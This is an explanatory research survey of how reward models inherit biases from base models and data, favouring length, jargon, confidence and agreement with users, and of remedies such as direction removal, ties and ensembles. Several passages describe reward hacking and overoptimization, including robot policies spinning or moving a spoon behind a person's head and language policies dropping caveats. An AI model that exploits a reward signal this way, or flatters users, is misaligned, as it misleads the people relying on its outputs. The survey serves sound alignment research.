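The same base-model influence that raises the reward for "certainly" when "yes" is approved can also favour "Love" over "Freedom". In the one-step update, both effects come from inner products between representations. A representation that made all responses equally unrelated would remove the unwanted leanings, but training on a comparison would then leave the rewards of all other responses unchanged. The goal can't be to remove the base model's influence altogether, because the reward model needs it to generalise.

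Neither family's leaning can easily be called an error either, since people disagree about whether love or freedom is the greater good. The stronger objection is that nobody chose the leaning, because developers usually select a base model for its performance. The results of Ahrabian and colleagues would encourage many developers to switch from Llama 3 to Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5. According to Christian and colleagues, that switch would also shift the reward model from agency towards communion, and developers would not see the change in RewardBench accuracy.

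Comparing model families reveals only the leanings on which they differ. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also compared the ten reward models with a ranking of thousands of things, people and concepts that 12,515 people had produced on a website. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 between two reward models but only 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models gave it an average rank of 320. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking but 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. The researchers think this gap may be a side effect of training models to avoid harmful content.

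The website's users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some disagreement was inevitable. The reward models may also resemble one another because they trained on similar preference data. Still, base models that learned from similar text could share biases that comparing them would not reveal. This also limits ensembles whose members come from different pretraining runs, because the members can disagree only where those runs differed.

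## Which features a reward model relies on when the data allow several

Preference data rarely test whether a reward model favours "Love" over "Freedom", but the responses in almost every comparison differ in length, tone and formatting, and these features often correlate with quality. A reward model can fit much of the data by relying on either quality or the features that correlate with it. Researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the labels in the training data without being a reason for them.

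### Why easily extracted features win

By 2021, some studies had shown that simple classifiers could recover grammatical structure from a language model's hidden representations with high accuracy, yet others had found that fine-tuned models often ignored that structure. One such model concluded that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In its training data, 90% of the sentence pairs with this kind of overlap had the label "entailment". But the model's representation also encoded who did what to whom, which was a better clue.

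Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, explained such choices with two quantities, extractability and evidence. Extractability is how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature. They measured it by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. A classifier that learns the feature from a few examples can predict the remaining labels, so they take few bits to send. Evidence is the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature but not the target feature, which determines the label.

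In their cleanest experiment, a network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, 200 counterexamples among 200,000 training sequences were enough to eliminate the errors. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, its MDL was about 400,000 bits, compared with 300 for the presence of a 1, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training sequences were counterexamples. Experiments with pretrained language models on generated English sentences supported the same relationship.

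Early in training, a reward model can rely more on a less reliable feature if that feature differs more between responses. Suppose a linear reward model has two features, correctness and length. The chosen response always scores 0.2 units higher on correctness. It is longer by 1 unit in 90% of pairs and shorter by 1 unit in the rest. Training starts from zero weights with a learning rate of 1. The first step changes each weight by half the average difference in its feature, so the weights become 0.1 for correctness and 0.4 for length. A correct but shorter answer then gains 0.02 points for correctness and loses 0.4 for length, so the model ranks it below its rival. Reversing that ranking takes about 250 steps. If the representation had made the difference in correctness 1 unit instead of 0.2, the model would have ranked every pair correctly after the first step.

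Unlike in the quality-and-length example, the two features here sometimes favor different responses, in one pair out of ten, but their scale still determines how long the wrong ranking lasts. Most reward models train for only a pass or two through the data, so this temporary preference can remain when training ends.

Pretraining can make better features easier to extract. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on data that supported a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. It concluded that pretraining can teach a model to prefer the grammatical rule, but only with abundant pretraining data.

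Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the idea under reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and a negative one otherwise. At first, a spurious feature, such as the word "review" after the rating, always accompanied the target. When the two features no longer always appeared together in testing, the policy earned more reward on tasks whose target was easier to extract. Harder targets also needed more counterexamples, which had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts in three tasks of increasing difficulty.

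Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which the policy failed to learn the basic task. Their rewards came from a fixed sentiment classifier, so the result is about the policy, not the reward model. If both have this bias, it can enter RLHF when the reward model learns from comparisons and again when the policy learns from the reward model.

### Accurate reward models with the wrong features

In simulated robot tasks, researchers know the true reward, so they can check what a reward model has learned. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements for each of three tasks. They trained a small reward network from scratch on these labels, then trained a robot policy on the learned reward.

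| Task | Reward model accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so the failure came from the reward rather than from the reinforcement learning.

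The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in those data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Distance to the mouth was the right feature, but the reward network learned the wrong function of it. Nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network could use signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, instead of absolute distance.

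Tien and colleagues then found that removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. Adding noise to the labels hurt performance. With some kinds of noise, the resulting policy was far worse even though the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Hiding the food from the feeding robot's reward model cut the success rate from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

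Remedies of this kind, including more data, a larger network and perfect labels, all failed on the scratching task. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch. The reward network could already have computed this from its other inputs, but, as with Lovering and colleagues' number sequences, the information was hard to extract.

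### What reward models memorize, and what they fall back on

Nobody can list the inputs of a language-based reward model in this way. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, approached the question through counterfactual memorization, which compares how a reward model treats a pair of responses when it has trained on that pair and when it has not:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training set}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

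Here $p(y^+ \succ y^-)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's choice. If it averages 0.95 for models that trained on the pair and 0.40 for those that did not, memorization is the difference, 0.55. The 0.40 also shows that what the models had learned from other pairs led them, on average, to favour the response the labeller rejected.

Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets in which people rated responses to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs of responses from 21 language models, rated by 1,400 people. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from a single Llama model, rated by 770 people. From each dataset, they drew 25 overlapping subsets and trained a reward model on each, starting from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each pair was in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They kept each person's pairs together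 so that no reward model could learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out one.

They trained for three passes through the data to study memorization, although one pass gave the best accuracy on new pairs. The two extra passes lowered that accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

To find what the memorized pairs had in common, the researchers measured 84 features of each response, including length, emotion, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' information about people and models. They then used a small network to predict the reward models' performance on each pair from the differences between the two responses. To identify which features mattered, they used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

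Training on a pair helped the reward models most when the preference was clear. PRISM users rated responses from 1 to 100, and a large gap between two ratings indicates a clear preference. As the gap grew, the models did steadily better on pairs they had trained on, but hardly any better on held-out pairs unless the gap was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because they think a good reward model would handle obvious cases by general rules and reserve memorization for subtle ones.

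The PRISM result is confounded because the training loss included a term that depended on the rating gap. The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, but the gap, which the researchers estimated from other people's annotations, still strongly predicted performance on training pairs. The researchers explain this by saying that increasing the lead on easy pairs is a safe way to lower the loss. That is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry loss, which falls very little as the lead grows further once it is already large. It is also unclear that memorizing close calls would be better, since many of those labels may be nearly random.

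Reward models also memorized incidental details of how the data were collected. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which language model had written each response. The reward models favoured the same language models as people did on average, so part of this preference came from the labels. But when a person chose the response from a generally less popular model, the reward models did much worse on the pair unless they had trained on it. In Community Alignment, the reward models did worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people differed from the others in that nearly all had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in their English proficiency or choice of topics.

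On unseen pairs, the reward models relied on simple rules and favoured longer, more complex and more compliant responses. They could learn exceptions, but mostly by memorizing individual pairs. In PRISM, the pairs they got right only after training on them often had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorize refusals. Their preference for compliance could be dangerous if it extends to harmful requests unlike those in the training data, where a refusal may be the right answer.

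Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. Memorization was slightly higher, performance on unseen pairs was not much better, and nearly the same features mattered. They draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. The estimates for single pairs are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. The links between features and memorization are correlations.

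### What the labels taught and what training added

If labellers prefer longer answers, other things being equal, an accurate model of their choices has to reward length. A reward model that favours long answers is therefore not necessarily wrong. Inductive bias can explain only a preference for length that goes beyond the one in the labels.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such preferences using pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate its length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrite the result without the exaggeration, so that both versions contained artifacts of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data scored them.

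The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. They favoured lists about as often as people did, but disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

The researchers then examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one response used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They concluded that the reward models may amplify such slight imbalances into strong preferences.

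Counting how often a reward model prefers each response exaggerates this effect, however. Suppose two responses differ only in jargon and labellers choose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A reward model that reproduces this rate exactly scores the response with jargon $\ln(0.544/0.456)$, or 0.18 points, higher, so it prefers that response in every such pair even though inductive bias has added nothing. The people who judged the rewritten pairs also favoured jargon less than the training labellers did, so some of the disagreement between the reward models and these judges comes from a difference between the two sets of human judgments. Vagueness is better evidence of amplification, because it correlated about equally with human choices in both sets, yet the reward models scored vague responses higher much more often than people chose them.

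A more direct test is to compare reward models that have the same training data but different base models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. Three came from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but had different base models. The researchers took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, added a wrong answer suggested by the user, and measured how often the reward model switched to agreeing with the user.

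| Reward model | Base model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 24% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31% |
| Skywork | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58% |
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa (older) | 63% |

The differences among the three Skywork models suggest that the base model, including its size, affects the result. The difference between the two Llama-based models, 31% and 58%, suggests that reward training also has an effect. Both comparisons are approximate because each reward model was tested only on the questions it could answer.

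Fein and colleagues also found that several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, now had the opposite bias. They gave the models school mathematics problems with correct answers of normal length (about 170 words), wordy correct answers (about 480 words), and wrong answers of normal length. The old DeBERTa model favoured wordy answers, while the newer models penalized wordiness so much that they more often ranked a wrong answer above a correct one.

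All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Scores also depended on the order of the options in a response and, to a small extent, on how closely its style resembled that of particular language models.

### Removing a feature from the representation

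If a reward model stores an unwanted feature along one direction of its hidden representation, engineers can remove that direction without retraining. Fein and colleagues collected pairs of texts that differ in the feature, averaged the representations on each side, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They then subtracted from each new representation $\mathbf{h}$ its component along $\mathbf{p}$. With a linear scoring layer, the new score is

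$$\big\langle \mathbf{u},\; \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p} \big\rangle = \big\langle \mathbf{u} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{p},\; \mathbf{h} \big\rangle,$$

so editing the representation has the same effect as deleting the direction from the scoring weights. A Gaussian prior with zero variance along $\mathbf{p}$ would also force this weight to zero. The difference is that training under such a prior would adjust the other weights to compensate, whereas the edit leaves them as they were.

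The method worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and, in most of the reward models, the order of options. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. With the uncertainty direction removed, every reward model tended to prefer direct answers on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where it ranked them incorrectly. Removing all three directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

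The same operation can also destroy useful information. In one test, the researchers appended the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence when they knew the right answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based model but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama-based model.

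Fein and colleagues found agreement with the user harder to remove. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other problem. They infer that the reward model represents agreement along the same direction as signals it needs. They also consider sensitivity to the style of particular language models too complex for a linear fix.

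### Changing the comparisons

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help either. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selective Tie Learning* that reliance on a spurious feature can persist even with unlimited data, because it results from the distribution of the data. The feature may predict the winner directly or correlate with features that do. Their argument uses a linear model and can't apply in every case. Unlimited data would reduce the spurious weight to zero if labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the features varied independently enough, though real labellers are unlikely to follow the model exactly.

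Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features, with the winner picked at random. If the model gives one response in a tie a lead of $m$, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big].$$

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when $m = 0$, and rises to 1.13 when $m = 2$. In the quality-and-length example, training on ties that differ only in length would move the length weight towards zero. Training on ties that the model already scores equally has no effect on it, so Moya and colleagues selected the ties with the largest score differences.

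The researchers tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained with DPO. In one task the model recommended hotels, and in another it chose safe responses, which usually contained more emojis than the unsafe ones. At test time the researchers reversed the spurious correlations. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on the hotel task and 68.4% on the emoji task, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties picked at random. The researchers knew the spurious features in advance and could change them without affecting quality, which is much harder with ordinary conversations.

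Bharadwaj and colleagues also added comparisons, but each of theirs had a winner and a loser. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the original choice as the winner. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but increased it from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The increases probably occurred because the feature appears only in the losing responses of these pairs, which teaches the reward model that it is bad rather than irrelevant. People like lists, and the reward models already favoured flattery less often than people did before fine-tuning.

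Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, changed the training loss instead, to handle several features at once. Under their loss, the preferred response must outscore the other by a larger margin when the two are similar on the listed features, since the labeller must then have chosen for some other reason. The loss also penalizes any correlation between the reward and those features within a batch. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar preference data and policies that depend less on shortcuts. But if longer answers are better on average, penalizing all correlation with length also makes the reward a worse measure of quality.

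### When removing one bias strengthens another

These remedies target features that someone has already identified. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested how penalizing one such feature affects others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the Llama-based Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token of the response. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. However, the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became less predictive of whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, although its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty had none of these effects.

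Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to a shift in optimization pressure. Hedging takes words, and reward models already score confident answers higher, so a policy penalized for length can raise its reward by dropping caveats. But the length penalty was large, at 8 points per 100 tokens, and some of the lost accuracy may come from brevity itself, because a short answer leaves less room to work out a fact.

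Removing the reward for length can shift a policy toward confident answers. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points for a long answer and 0.2 for a confident one. Before optimization, half of a policy's answers are long and hedged, and half are short and confident. Both kinds earn 0.2 points, so optimization does not change the proportions. Without the reward for length, the confident answers score 0.2 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, optimization then raises their odds from 1:1 to $e^2$:1, so they make up 88% of the output. If the long and short answers had been equally confident, removing the length reward would not have changed the policy's confidence.

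A benchmark that scores a fixed set of responses would give the edited reward model the same result in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues proved this more generally. They constructed four starting policies and showed that the same edit, depending on the policy, removes a bias cleanly, removes it with side effects, replaces it with another bias, or overcorrects and lowers true quality. No statistic computed on the fixed responses can distinguish these outcomes, even with access to the true reward.

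They also re-tested two published corrections for length bias on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. One, a calibration method, reduced the overall correlation between reward and length on a set of chat prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection is made among responses to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before calibration. The other correction, Fein and colleagues' own, improved results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

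Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough to show that it had eliminated a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward model and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the policies' responses.

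## What disagreement within an ensemble measures, and what it misses

Corrections for length, flattery and similar biases work only on features that someone has already identified. An ensemble might flag unreliable scores without that knowledge. Engineers train several reward models for the same task, score every response with all of them, and treat the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. The models should agree when the comparison data determine a response's score and disagree when the score depends on the implicit prior.

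A reward model can be uncertain about a pair of responses for two reasons. Labellers may split evenly on similar pairs, so that more data will not help and a single well-trained model already gives a probability near one half. Or the training comparisons may have no bearing on the pair, and more data would help. Statisticians call this second kind epistemic uncertainty, and ensemble disagreement is supposed to measure it.

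The reward models in an ensemble usually differ in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data, and their disagreement can reflect only such differences. A bias they all inherit from the same base model will not show up as disagreement.

### The spread in a linear scoring layer

For a scoring layer on fixed features, one can work out exactly where the disagreement comes from. Each gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss adds to the weights $\mathbf{u}$ some multiple of the differences $\mathbf{d}_i$ between chosen and rejected features. After $t$ steps,

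$$\mathbf{u}(t) = \mathbf{u}(0) + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i.$$

Let $\mathbf{v}$ be a direction orthogonal to every $\mathbf{d}_i$, so that no training pair differs along it. Then $\langle \mathbf{u}(t), \mathbf{v}\rangle = \langle \mathbf{u}(0), \mathbf{v}\rangle$ at every time $t$, whatever the labels are, so training never changes the weights' component along $\mathbf{v}$.

Now take two new responses whose features differ by $\mathbf{e}$, and split $\mathbf{e}$ into a part $\mathbf{e}_\parallel$ that the training differences span and a part $\mathbf{e}_\perp$ at right angles to them. The lead of one response over the other is

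$$\langle \mathbf{u}(t), \mathbf{e}\rangle = \langle \mathbf{u}(t), \mathbf{e}_\parallel\rangle + \langle \mathbf{u}(0), \mathbf{e}_\perp\rangle.$$

Training can bring the members into agreement on the first term. If each initial weight has variance $s^2$, the second term still has variance $s^2\|\mathbf{e}_\perp\|^2$ across the ensemble after training, and this variance comes only from differences in initialization.

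In the quality-and-length example, the training difference is $(1, 3)$, and the better but shorter response differs from the other by $(1, -1)$. The component of this second difference perpendicular to $(1, 3)$ is $(1.2, -0.4)$, with a squared length of 1.6. When the training pairs have a lead of 2 points, the better response's lead across the ensemble has a mean of −0.4, as before, and a standard deviation of $1.26s$. With $s = 1$, this is the posterior distribution from the earlier example, and the members disagree about which response is better. With $s = 0.01$, practically every member scores the better response lower. The training comparisons are the same in both cases and contain no evidence about which of these two responses is better.

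A Bayesian would choose $s$ to express a belief about the reward, but in an ordinary ensemble it is usually a default chosen for stable training. Changing the optimizer does not remove the spread's dependence on $s$. If Adam moves both weights by equal amounts, as it roughly does in this example, the spread becomes $1.41s$.

Real preference datasets often have more comparisons than the representation has dimensions, so few directions are exactly at right angles to every training difference. The differences may still be very small along many directions. If $\lambda$ is the average squared size of the training differences along a direction, each step with learning rate $\eta$ closes at most about $\eta\lambda/4$ of the gap between two members' weights along it. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, at least roughly 78% of the initial gap remains after 1,000 steps.

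Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built an ensemble of nearly this kind. They partly trained one reward model from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 50,000 comparisons, then froze everything below the scoring layer. They added nine more scoring layers, each with 2,048 weights, and trained all ten in parallel. On preferred responses from *RewardBench*, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4 (a typical spread of about 2 points). Arbitrary offsets could explain that spread, but they would not change the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, which also varied substantially. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation to limited data and the randomness of optimization. Since the ten layers shared their features, their data and a single combined loss, most of that randomness must have come from the starting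 weights.

### Ensembles that share a base model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble could show which comparisons are worth paying people to label. They fine-tuned every member from the same small language model, each with its own randomly initialized scoring layer. To add variety, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member. They used the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected.

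The main experiment used a 417-million-parameter ensemble to select 4,096 training comparisons, each from 16 random candidates. It tested three ways of picking the most informative candidate. One method picked the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. Another picked the pair to which a randomly chosen member gave the highest reward. The third picked the pair with a predicted probability closest to one half, without using disagreement. None of them did significantly better than choosing at random.

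The failure might have come from the selection rules, or all the comparisons might have been about equally useful. To examine the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and used its predictions to generate new labels. This gave them the correct probability for every pair, so they could compare each ensemble's error with its disagreement. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, which means disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensembles' average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated, so the ensembles represented the labellers' inconsistency much better than their own uncertainty. Reweighting the comparisons made no significant difference.

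This test may even have made the ensembles look better than they are. The probabilities used as the correct answers came from a reward model, so any mistake that model shared with the ensemble was not counted as an error.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. The same selection method had helped an earlier team in about three quarters of simulated robot and Atari tasks, where the networks did not start from a pretrained language model. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because it stays close to what the model learned in pretraining, which also keeps the members from exploring other rewards that fit the data. A larger ensemble helps a little, and Gleave and Irving speculate that thousands of members might be enough.

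### Cautious ways of combining the scores

Disagreement can be a poor guide to what to label and still protect against exploitation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of an ensemble into one reward:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_k).$$

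The minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. The variance penalty lowers the reward of any response on which the members disagree. The table shows the three rules applied to invented scores from five members, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
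| Poor answer that one member overrates | 6, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Poor answer that all members overrate | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The cautious rules rank the answer that one member overrates below the sound answer, while the mean ranks it above. All three rules give the highest reward to the answer that every member overrates.

Coste and colleagues used a design from earlier work on scaling laws for overoptimization, in which a larger "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters. The members of each ensemble had the same base model and data and differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and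 the order of the examples.

The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70% to 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimization when responses were selected by the ensemble's minimum score or with a variance penalty, but there was when they were selected by the mean score and the labels were noisy.

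Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score. During training on noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty. A policy that maximizes the mean evidently moves towards responses that some members overrate.

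Banerjee and colleagues instead multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the variance of the ensemble's scores for it. They trained 80 small policies with this rule and 80 with an ordinary penalty, then scored them all with a larger reward model. Average scores did not differ significantly, but the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. Part of this drop may have come from a stronger penalty overall, rather than from targeting the responses the members disagreed on. The variance averaged above 4 on *RewardBench*, and if it was as high during training, the rule made the penalty several times stronger, which alone would keep policies closer to the starting policy.

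### Why the scores need a common zero

Taking the minimum makes sense only if the members' scores are comparable, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure that they are. Suppose one member scores two responses to a prompt at 1 and 3, and another scores them at 13 and 11. The members disagree about which response is better, but the minimum is always the first member's score, so the second member has no influence. The median has the same problem. With the mean, the members' offsets cancel in any comparison of responses to the same prompt.

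This is why Eisenstein and colleagues added their centring penalty, which for each pair is

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

with $\eta = 0.01$. The term depends on the sum of the two scores and not on their difference, so it can move the offsets without favouring either response. In the example, it would pull the scores towards −1 and 1 for the first member and 1 and −1 for the second. The minimum is then −1 for both responses, a tie that properly reflects the disagreement.

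### Equal accuracy, different choices

If ensemble members are too similar because they share a base model, one remedy is to pretrain several. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text drawn from a common web corpus. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: Reddit post summaries, helpful dialogue, and factually consistent news summaries.

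The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data, so validation accuracy would have given a developer little reason to prefer one to another. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

The reward models' choices diverged when they had many responses to choose from. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time. The models also overrated their own picks, scoring them 2.21 points above a random summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 1.96 points above a random summary, and models from different runs only 1.68. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings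 of the policy's responses also diverged, especially across pretraining runs and under a weak KL penalty.

This disagreement is a measurable form of underspecification. Reward models trained on the same comparisons had accuracies within a percentage point of each other on familiar pairs, but they differed on which of 64 summaries was best. Their choice depended partly on the pretraining seed, which isn't chosen to reflect anyone's values.

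Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models, either from different pretraining runs or from different fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response above one from the starting policy. Responses selected by single reward models scored higher in 85.3% of comparisons on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue.

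| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The plain mean did best in every column. On summaries, every ensemble built from different pretraining runs beat every ensemble built from different fine-tuning runs, regardless of the rule. On dialogue, the choice of rule mattered more than the choice of seeds. The cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller reward models on summaries.

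During reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed overoptimization. With the smallest reward models on dialogue, the researchers halved the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. The average score the larger model gave the policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble. The larger model had trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some errors with the ensembles. The researchers found more overoptimization when they used a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge instead.

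These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, and the labels may explain part of the difference. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the summaries and dialogue, whereas Coste and colleagues used labels generated by a neural network, the gold model. If the gold model scored lists or long answers higher than they deserved, and the small reward models learned to do the same, the experiment would have counted the shared error as correct.

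### Failures that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found changes in the policies' writing that no ensemble prevented. On the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data contained a list. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% with three of the five members of the pretraining ensemble, and with the ensemble itself. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On the news task, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers.

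The five pretraining runs used the same architecture, web corpus and training objective, and the reward models built on them were trained on the same comparisons. An error from any of these sources appears in every member of the ensemble, so averaging cannot remove it and disagreement does not show it.

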